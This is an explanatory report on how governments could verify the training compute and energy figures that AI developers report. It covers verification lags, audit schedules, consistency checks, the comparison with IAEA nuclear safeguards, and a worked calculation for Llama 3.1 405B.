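# Compute and energy reporting as a tool of AI oversight: late checks, audit schedules and self-reported figures

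## Compute and energy reports: what they contain and how they are checked

In compute and energy reporting, companies that train AI models, or run the data centres where the training happens, tell a government how much computation or electricity they use. Some companies also publish these figures voluntarily. Governments want them because the most capable models take enormous amounts of both, so a large figure suggests that someone is building a model they may want to examine. The European Union, for example, attaches extra legal duties to general-purpose models whose training exceeds a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold.

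Companies usually calculate their own compute and energy figures. These self-reported figures may well be accurate, but the overseer cannot know that until someone else checks them, which may happen months or years later, or never. In the meantime, a figure's usefulness depends on how it could be wrong and what the overseer plans to do with it.

### Training compute and FLOP

A computer trains a model by repeatedly doing arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, to adjust the model's internal values (its parameters). Nearly all of this arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. Each step, such as one addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

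This total is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

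In practice, no training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% for language models.

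The EU has set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% utilisation would take about 29 days to reach that threshold.

### Electricity and PUE

An H100 draws 700 watts, so those 10,000 chips draw 7 megawatts, and over 29 days they use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours. That leaves out the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

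Data centre operators describe the overhead with a ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE). The ISO standard *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026) defines PUE as a data centre's total energy use over twelve continuous months divided by the energy use of its computing equipment over the same months. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overhead use half a kilowatt-hour for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment. The average PUE reported in the survey behind Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) was 1.52. Weighting sites by capacity lowers the average to 1.36, and new large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower.

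In principle, one can estimate computation from metered electricity. Dividing the total by the PUE, and then by the power that each chip and its share of the server draw, gives chip-hours. Multiplying these by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation gives FLOP. Each step needs an assumption. The usual range of utilisation alone changes the result threefold, and meter readings do not show whether a chip is training a new model or answering users' questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* raises the same limit for a tamper-detecting power meter that measures individual chips, which could show that its readings were genuine but not what the chip was computing. If the type of chip is known, electricity use gives a fair idea of the most computation a site could have done, but it is a much weaker guide to how much training went on there.

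### Why regulators chose these quantities

Overseers use compute as a stand-in for how dangerous a model is, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and that a developer can estimate the amount before training starts and calculate it cheaply afterwards. Compute also tracks cost, so thresholds based on it leave out small companies and universities. They do not think compute is a good measure of risk, because better algorithms keep reducing the amount that a given capability requires, and some models that take a lot of compute are harmless. They therefore want regulators to use thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

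Compute and energy use can be checked mainly because people outside the company can see some of it. A big training run needs a large building full of specialised chips and a matching power supply, whereas a company's internal safety tests leave few traces outside the company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that cloud companies that rent out chips already record their customers' usage for billing and for managing capacity. Electricity suppliers also meter how much power their customers use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty on AI development, adds that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so states could share it more readily.

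Records from cloud providers and utilities do not always provide an independent check on a developer's report. Several of the largest developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so the records from those data centres are also self-reported. When a site generates its own power, much of its consumption may not appear on the utility's meter.

### From the chip to the regulator

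Suppose the 29-day run above starts on 1 March. Software on the cluster logs which chips were working, for how long and how fast. The raw logs are unwieldy. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. The logs may therefore be summarised before anyone uses them in a calculation.

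Next, the company turns the averages into a total, either by multiplying chips, time, peak speed and utilisation or by counting operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an industry body, calls counting operations more precise and often preferable, while Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware calculation to regulators, partly because it reveals fewer trade secrets. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow any method, provided that the company's best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and expect the company to document its assumptions.

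The company files its figure on 30 April. An outside auditor gets access to the logs and finishes checking them on 31 October.

The reporting delay is the time between using the compute or energy and reporting it, here one month from the end of the run. The checking delay is the time from the report to a completed check by someone other than the reporter, here six months. Together they make up the verification lag, which is seven months from the end of the run. For the compute that the company used on the first day of March, the lag is eight months. The lag continues after a regulator receives the report until someone completes the check, and it continues indefinitely if nobody does.

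Energy figures tend to be late because of the period they cover. A PUE covers twelve months, so nobody can complete a calendar-year figure that includes a site's January electricity use until the end of December. The ISO standard recommends updating the ratio every month over a rolling twelve-month period. This helps, but each update still combines the new month's data with data from the previous eleven.

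The reporting delay can also be negative, when a company announces a run before starting it and the reported figure is a forecast. An overseer can check whether the plan is internally consistent, but must check again later to see whether the company followed it.

The remaining term, audit cadence, means how often checks happen and whether the developer filing the reports can predict them. If audits come every October, a developer with something to hide knows in November that it has most of a year before the next one. Holding the yearly audit on a random date costs the auditor about the same and doesn't give the developer that assurance.

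### Four ways a report can be wrong

1. Measurement error. The company tries to get the number right and misses. Its estimate of utilisation may be off, or an engineer may look up a chip's peak speed for the wrong number format, which can double the result, since chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.
2. A convenient reporting boundary. The reporting boundary is the rule that says which runs, machines and overheads a figure includes. Where the rule leaves room, the company can take the reading that suits it, and every number in the report may still be true.
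3. Omission. A whole training run or data centre appears in no report at all.
4. Deliberate falsehood. The company states a number that it knows to be wrong.

The rules on what to count deserve more attention, because they can change a compute figure substantially even when everyone reports honestly. Developers often train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate that text, although they acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. The European Commission counts it when the data is not publicly accessible, including the compute for samples that the developer discarded. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the training itself and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private data for it, the total is above the EU threshold under the Commission's rule but below it under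 Erben and colleagues' rule.

Fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run, raised a similar question. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised leaving it out, because it usually came to around 1% of the main run. A year later Erben and colleagues, who do count it, cited an estimate of about 20% for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The amount of compute that an exclusion leaves out can therefore grow from negligible to large fairly quickly.

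PUE also depends on where operators measure. ISO allows them to measure the energy of computing equipment at the equipment or further upstream, at the output of the backup power system. The upstream reading includes losses on the way to the servers, so it overstates the computing share and lowers the PUE. The standard therefore requires operators to state which measuring point they used, and recommends points closer to the equipment for any reported PUE of 1.15 or lower.

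### What a consistency test can catch

The easiest test is a concordance check, which compares estimates of the same quantity made by different methods. Erben and colleagues propose that the EU require companies to report training compute by both the hardware method and the design method. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance.

This check works well against large mistakes, such as a wrong unit, but less well against deliberate false reporting, for two reasons. First, honest estimates also differ. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both calculations, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4, and Erben and colleagues put the usual maximum at 2. A company that used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is within that range and below the EU threshold. Companies just above the threshold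 have the most to gain from a small lie, and the test is least able to detect one there. Second, both estimates rely on inputs from the same company, so they will still agree if it understates its utilisation and its training data in proportion. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this and say that direct verification would require a regulator or trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

The check is stronger when one of the estimates comes from a source other than the developer. Erben and colleagues suggest inferring hardware hours from energy use as a further comparison. If the utility supplies the energy figure, a developer that lies has to make its report consistent with a number it does not control. The comparison is still rough, for the reasons above.

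Comparing hardware logs with a count from the model's design doesn't always reveal compute that a company left out of its report. The logs tend to include everything the chips did, while the design-based count includes only what someone chose to count, so a gap between them can expose an exclusion. If the company applies the same exclusion to both, there is no gap.

Checks on reported figures cannot reveal a run that nobody declared, because there are no figures to compare. Finding such a run requires an outside record of what chips exist and who has them. Regulators could have cloud companies identify their biggest customers, or keep a map of large clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' documents, satellite images and inspections, but warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. With such a record, an overseer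 can attempt compute accounting, which means comparing all declared and checked uses of a set of chips with their total capacity to show that nothing large is missing. The declared uses must also be believable. The same paper notes that an AI company might arouse suspicion if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

### Three uses of a report

How much lag is tolerable depends on what the report is for.

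A check meant to stop an activity has to finish before the activity does. Erben and colleagues class a notice on the first day of training as late for prevention, and a notice after the run as too late. An overseer who only wants to delay a model's release has longer, but a seven-month check is still too slow if the developer plans to release in three months. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which the check comes before training. A developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the compute provider verifies the notice before granting access to the chips. This avoids a lag at that stage, but the provider has verified only the notice, not how the chips are later used. A rough figure is often enough here to show that a run deserves a closer look.

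If the aim is to penalise a company afterwards, checks can take much longer, even years, provided that the records survive and the law still permits a penalty. *Governing Through the Cloud* distinguishes keeping records from reporting them, and for this purpose keeping them may be enough, since a cloud provider can hold its usage data and hand it over on a legal demand or after an accident. The figures must be precise, though, because a company facing a fine for a true figure 20% over the threshold will answer that the rules allowed for an error of 30%.

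Late or inaccurate reports matter least when they are used for statistics. A government that wants to know how much computing its economy uses, or how much electricity its data centres take, can generally work with last year's numbers, and one false return among hundreds does little damage unless it comes from a very large site. Adding up the returns partly cancels random measurement errors, but not errors caused by a measurement boundary that many operators share. If most operators measure at a point that lowers their reported PUE, the national average will be too low by about as much as the typical return.

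## How soon a check must come: nuclear safeguards and the length of a training run

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states use civilian nuclear material peacefully, decides how late a check can come by estimating how long a state would need to turn a given material into weapon parts. It aims to detect any loss within about that time. For AI, the same rule would base the deadline on the length of a training run, because an overseer who wants to stop a forbidden run needs results before it ends.

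### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check that none of it goes missing. Diversion is the IAEA's term for removing declared material to make weapons or for unknown purposes. Inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter and how soon they must notice the loss.

The relevant amount of material is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium with less than 20% uranium-235, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from critical masses.

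The deadline comes from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon. The IAEA assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes and assembled the non-nuclear parts. The conversion time doesn't include transporting the material or assembling the weapon.

In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and said that this should roughly match the conversion time. It then set a goal for each class of material:

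| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as oxides, fresh fuel mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, natural uranium and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

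The materials in the last row get a full year because a state would first have to enrich the uranium or put the material through a reactor.

Inspection intervals match conversion times only loosely for the material that can be made into a weapon fastest. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish weapon components about three weeks before the next one. The glossary doesn't explain the gap, but weekly inspections would presumably cost a lot and disrupt the plants. The IAEA also allows longer timeliness goals in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity, since a state with no secret plants would need more time to convert what it took.

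These goals apply to abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once or over a short time. To catch a state that removes a little at a time, inspectors compare what a plant received and shipped over a longer accounting period with what it still holds.

### The length of a run as conversion time

In AI oversight, a compute threshold corresponds to the significant quantity, and the training run, which uses chips and electricity to produce a model, corresponds to conversion. The end of the run is a natural deadline for a check because a trained model is so easy to spread. Shavit's (2023) proposal for monitoring AI chips, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that once a forbidden run has produced a model, people can copy its weights (the parameters set in training) undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

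Shavit writes that large training runs last weeks or months, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on uses of thousands of chips over multiple months. The research group Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with newer chips and algorithms.

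Two to six months is a reasonable working range for the length of a training run. By the IAEA's reasoning, an overseer would then need results within that time of the run's start. That is close to the IAEA's schedule for irradiated fuel, while a yearly audit would be more like its schedule for natural uranium.

A training run can cross a fixed compute threshold long before it finishes. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example needed 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. A single run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under five hours. No programme of visits is fast enough to prevent that, so an overseer who wants to act before the threshold is crossed has to check the developer's plans before training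 begins. Inspections during training can still interrupt a run before the developer has a finished model.

The nuclear figures are also much more stable than computing times. The IAEA published the same significant quantities and conversion times in 2022 as in 2001, because they depend on physics and chemistry. But the time needed to perform a given amount of computation falls whenever someone builds a larger cluster.

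### The odds of a timely check

Suppose an overseer checks a developer every T days, and a training run of D days is equally likely to start at any point between checks. The chance that a check falls during the run is D/T, capped at 1.

If a check takes c days to produce results, only a check in the first D − c days of the run will produce them before the run ends. The chance of having results in time is (D − c)/T when T is at least D − c, and 1 when checks are more frequent than that.

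Take a 90-day run and a check that needs 30 days. With annual checks, the chance that a check falls within the run is 90/365, or about 25%. The chance of having results in time is 60/365, or about 16%. The table gives the same calculation for other schedules, and for runs at either end of the working range:

| Frequency of checks | Check falls within a 90-day run | Results before a 90-day run ends | Results before a 60-day run ends | Results before a 180-day run ends |
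|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 25% | 16% | 8% | 41% |
| Half-yearly | 49% | 33% | 16% | 82% |
| Quarterly | 99% | 66% | 33% | 100% |

A quarterly check almost always falls during a 90-day run, but a third of the time the results arrive after the run has ended. To be sure of getting results before the run ends, the overseer would have to check at least every 60 days.

More frequent checks do not help if each check takes longer than the run. The auditor in the earlier example needed six months, so it has no chance of stopping a 90-day run, even if a new audit starts every week.

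These odds assume that the developer has not timed its run to avoid the checks. Such timing is easy when a yearly audit has a fixed date. Even quarterly checks fail if the developer knows the dates, because a 90-day run that starts just after one check will end at about the time of the next, a month before that check produces results.

The overseer can prevent this by making a check equally likely on every day, regardless of when the last one took place. Some checks will then fall close together and leave long gaps elsewhere, which lowers the chance of timely results to 1 − e^(−(D − c)/T), where T is now the average interval. For the 90-day run, this gives 15% with one check a year on average, 28% with two and 48% with four. The reduction is very small when checks are rare but becomes substantial when they are frequent. If the overseer can check every 60 days, a fixed timetable is better,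 because a 90-day run cannot be timed to avoid the checks.

All these figures also assume that a check which comes in time will find the violation. The IAEA, however, plans its sampling for a 90% chance of detection where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts low assurance. For half-yearly checks on a 90-day run, these rates would reduce the 33% in the table to 30% or 7%. A check in the first few days is also weaker because little computation has happened yet, so the auditor must rely on the developer's plans to judge how large the run will become.

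### How quickly old figures go stale

Even a correct figure for a finished run soon becomes a poor guide to the largest runs under way. If the largest runs grow g-fold each year, an m-month-old figure is too low by a factor of g^(m/12). At 4.5-fold growth, an 18-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 9.5.

That growth rate is close to the average since 2010, which Epoch AI puts at 4.4-fold a year for AI models. For frontier language models since 2020, its dashboard of November 2026 gives 5-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At 5-fold a year, the 18-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 11. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the rate is 4-fold to 6-fold, which gives a factor of 8 to 15. Even after the seven-month verification lag in the earlier example, a figure would be too low by a factor of about 2.6.

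If an overseer's latest audited figure for the largest training run is 10²⁶ FLOP and is 18 months old, the largest run today is probably closer to 10²⁷. Longer training accounts for about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that growth could slow when runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

By one measure, model capabilities have grown even faster than the compute that goes into them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. At that rate it doubles five times in eighteen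 months, so the best models now handle tasks about 32 times as long as the best models could eighteen months ago.

METR's trend holds up fairly well to reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change would put the growth in task length over 18 months between about 23-fold and 47-fold, instead of 32-fold. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Being able to do tasks 32 times as long doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous, but an overseer who judges current models by last year's audits is likely to underestimate them by more than the growth in compute suggests.

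### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Shavit uses the IAEA comparison to argue that verification is possible. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, depending on how long they run and how the operator arranges them, yet states found a way to check one another. AI chips pose a similar problem, because they can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

Other proposals rely more on the comparison. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment because both need a hard-to-produce input that governments could therefore regulate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's system a "vital role model" and proposes counterparts to its methods, including data-centre audits, tamper-resistant reporting by chips and energy monitoring.

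The comparison works best for counting equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments gave them access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

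The inspection workload may be manageable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 inventory items and checks 25,000 seals a year. It also estimates that if the world had 2.5 billion usable chips and a violation occupied 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips annually for a 90% chance of detecting it. Because the assumed violation lasts a year, the estimate doesn't show whether inspectors would detect a three-month run in time.

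### Where it breaks down

An inspector who arrives late at a nuclear plant can still weigh the uranium, measure its isotopes, compare the results with the plant's records, and repeat the measurements if anyone disputes them. Environmental samples can reveal traces of nuclear material that a state never declared.

Computation leaves no comparable residue. A chip used for a forbidden training run in the spring looks the same in the autumn as one used to answer users' questions. The remaining evidence is records and model weights, most of them held by the developer, who can delete or falsify the records and move the weights elsewhere.

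Shavit proposes a way to make computation leave evidence. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could then repeat parts of the training to test whether the transcript leads to the snapshots. If this worked, inspectors could tell with high probability whether a forbidden run had happened in the past few months. The design needs chips with suitable security features, which many of those already sold in 2023 lacked.

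Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and a verifier re-runs some of the declared work. Rival states would have to re-run the work in a data centre that both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". In 2024 they thought the vast majority of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the stored data may also include medical records or state secrets, and suggests keeping it for a short period, perhaps days. Storing data from a model's use would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so cost is not the obstacle to keeping it longer. But once a company has deleted the data, nobody can re-run the work that used it. A short retention period would therefore force the overseer to check within days, however long the run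 lasts.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that the IAEA can hold states to account because its inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and that AI capabilities have "no equivalent". An "IAEA for AI" that didn't solve this measurement problem would, it argues, copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work. The objection is persuasive for rules about what a model can do, but less so for rules about compute, because inspectors can count chips and meter power. They would still have to establish what the chips were doing.

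Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, and that it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but still finds the comparison useful, partly because researchers can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

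The IAEA's detection goals cover material that states have declared, but in the 1990s undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. In 1993 the agency began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A developer with a secret cluster could likewise pass every inspection of its declared sites, however frequent the inspections were.

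## One training run calculated three ways: Llama 3.1 405B

An auditor with access to a developer's declared sites and records still has to calculate a total from those records. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published enough information for outsiders to calculate the size of the training run in three ways.

The model has 405 billion parameters. According to Meta's research paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with up to 16,384 H100 chips and a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's model card, a summary that accompanies the downloadable model, is titled *Llama 3.1 8B* but covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1. It lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the largest.

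Few developers publish this much. Erben and colleagues cite two sections of Meta's paper as an example of the documentation a regulator should receive, although Meta left out the training dates and full details of the data. The European Open Source AI Index also lists the training process as incompletely documented. Newer models are even harder to study. When Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use. Erben and colleagues based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' staff.

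### Counting from the model

To predict the next token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. For Llama:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

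The result matches Meta's stated budget, but Meta probably used the same formula, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text, and about 5% of Llama's training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A more detailed calculation cited by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the simple formula falls about 6% short. Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for the model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens. At that rate, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

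Using the wrong parameter count can cause a much larger error. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. For these models, N should include only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, puts Trinity Large at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 400 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for each token. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times too much and well above the EU threshold.

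### Counting from the hardware

The second method multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second with the 16-bit numbers that Meta used. At that speed, 30.84 million chip-hours would produce 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 4.4 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43% for different stages of the run, which gives a range of 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

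At 40% utilisation, the hardware total is 16% above the simple count from the model. Downtime may explain part of the gap. During one 54-day period, Meta had 466 interruptions, and its useful training time was "higher than 90%". If the chip-hours include the interruptions and the utilisation figure doesn't, the hardware method counts work that never happened. At 41% utilisation with 10% of the hours lost, the total falls to 4.05 × 10²⁵, almost exactly the detailed count. The agreement may be partly luck, because Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%, and Meta doesn't specify whether the hours include fine-tuning.

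The two methods also have more in common than they appear to. Developers usually calculate utilisation by counting the operations that the model needs for one training step, then dividing by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Nvidia's instructions use this formula:

utilisation = FLOP per step ÷ (seconds per step × number of chips × peak speed)

When an auditor puts this utilisation figure into the hardware calculation, the number of chips and the peak speed cancel out, leaving the FLOP per step multiplied by the number of steps. This is the first method again, so the two totals have to agree, apart from downtime. For a more independent comparison, the auditor would need a measure of utilisation from the chips' activity counters.

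### Working from energy

Multiplying 30.84 million GPU-hours by the H100's rated 700 watts gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for the chips alone. Meta describes the 700 watts as peak power "adjusted for power usage efficiency", but it is the chip's rating, with no visible allowance for cooling or other overhead.

On Hugging Face, which hosts the model card, the user mrchrisadams asked in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training* how Meta had calculated the run's carbon emissions, and pointed out that Meta's link led to a paper apparently about Google. The discussion quotes Meta's Llama 2 paper, which used rated power and left out cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. Meta may well have done the same for Llama 3.1. Its emissions figures for all three model sizes work out at about 0.41 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of rated chip energy, and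 the ratio would be the same for each size if Meta had calculated emissions from chip hours rather than meter readings.

To estimate what a meter at the data centre would have shown, one has to adjust for the chips' average power draw, the rest of the equipment and the PUE. The table uses illustrative values for all three:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chip power, as a share of rated power | 75% | 85% | 95% |
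| Energy for the chips | 16.2 GWh | 18.3 GWh | 20.5 GWh |
| Addition for other server parts and the network | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Energy for all computing equipment | 20.2 GWh | 25.7 GWh | 32.8 GWh |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Energy for the data centre | 22.3 GWh | 30.8 GWh | 42.7 GWh |

The low total is close to the simple 21.6 GWh figure only because the reduction for chip power happens to offset the additions. Measurements could replace some of these assumptions, though the chips' built-in power sensors also have faults.

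An overseer who starts with a meter reading of, say, 30.8 GWh has to work backwards to the training compute. With the middle values, each chip-hour takes 1.0 kilowatt-hour at the meter, which gives the correct 30.84 million chip-hours. The low values give 42.7 million and the high values 22.3 million. If the overseer also knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the training compute could be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the lowest figure is above the EU threshold, so the reading would justify a closer look, provided the site used the electricity for training.

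Frequent power readings might help show whether a data centre was running one large training job or many small ones. Meta found that its chips could all raise or lower their power use at the same moment, for example when they paused to save their work, and that this could change the data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. Many small, unconnected jobs would be less likely to move together. But Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use when a state is trying to disguise it.

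### What happens when the inputs are false

Llama easily passes the concordance check because its model-based and hardware-based totals differ by a factor of only 1.16. But under the tenfold limit that Erben and colleagues propose, a company could report a hardware-based total of 4.4 × 10²⁵ and a model-based total of 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold, and still pass. A regulator would do better to ask for the underlying figures whenever the totals differ by more than a factor of two, the usual maximum for honest estimates.

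Suppose a dishonest developer carried out the same run but divided both the token count and the chip-hours by five before reporting them, giving 3.1 trillion tokens and 6.2 million hours. The model-based total would be 7.6 × 10²⁴ and the hardware total 8.8 × 10²⁴. Both would be below the threshold, and the ratio between them would still be 1.16. An energy figure divided by five would also be consistent with these totals.

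Outside evidence about the chips makes this kind of lie much harder. Running 16,384 chips continuously for 78 days takes 30.84 million chip-hours. If a cloud provider or an inspector confirms those hours, the developer would have to claim 8% utilisation to report the same false hardware total. Utilisation is usually at least about 20%, which would still give 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer could still claim that the chips spent most of those 78 days on other work. Compute accounting is meant to deal with this, in Scher and Thiergart's version by requiring a data centre to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million H100 hours, so to rule out such a run, a verifier would have to confirm other uses for at least 77% of the 30.84 million hours.

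The same calculation applies to chips outside the declared run. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100s, of which the Llama run used at most 16,384. Over 78 days, the other 8,000 or so could have performed 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a second model above the EU threshold.

Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This has some basis, since Meta used experiments of at most 10²² FLOP to predict Llama 405B's score on a science test, and the prediction was only slightly too low. But better training methods can also make a model perform unusually well for its compute. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions,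 and o1-high scored 77%. A surprisingly high score is therefore a reason to ask questions, but weak evidence of a false report.

### What the total includes

Readers can mistake what a reported figure covers. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, attributed 39.3 million chip-hours to Llama 405B, but that figure covers all three sizes of the model and is 27% too high for the largest. The site also estimated the electricity use at over 11 GWh, although multiplying its own figures for hours and chip power gives 27.5 GWh.

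Deliberate choices about which computation to count can have larger effects. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state, and would generally exclude the rest. For Llama, how much these choices matter depends on the kind of work.

**Recomputation.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the compute estimate from 6ND to 8ND, and Llama's total from 3.8 to 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta avoided recomputation for texts of up to 8,000 tokens. If it recomputed everything for the longer texts, which made up about 800 billion tokens, the total would rise by less than 2%. Utilisation figures like Meta's exclude recomputation, but a counter that records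 everything the chips do would include it.

Erben and colleagues exclude failed runs and experiments because they do not contribute to the final parameters. Each of the small experiments that Meta used to choose Llama's size took at most 0.03% of the main run's compute. Excluding a failed full-scale run would change the total far more. If the developer restarts from scratch, the failed run doesn't count, but if it continues from saved parameters, the earlier work does. An auditor would need the saved versions of the model to tell which happened.

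Erben and colleagues estimate that one part of Llama's fine-tuning, training on example answers, took about 1% of the main run's compute. They had to guess how many examples Meta used in each step. Meta carried out six rounds of fine-tuning, so if the estimate covers only one round, the total would be nearer 6%.

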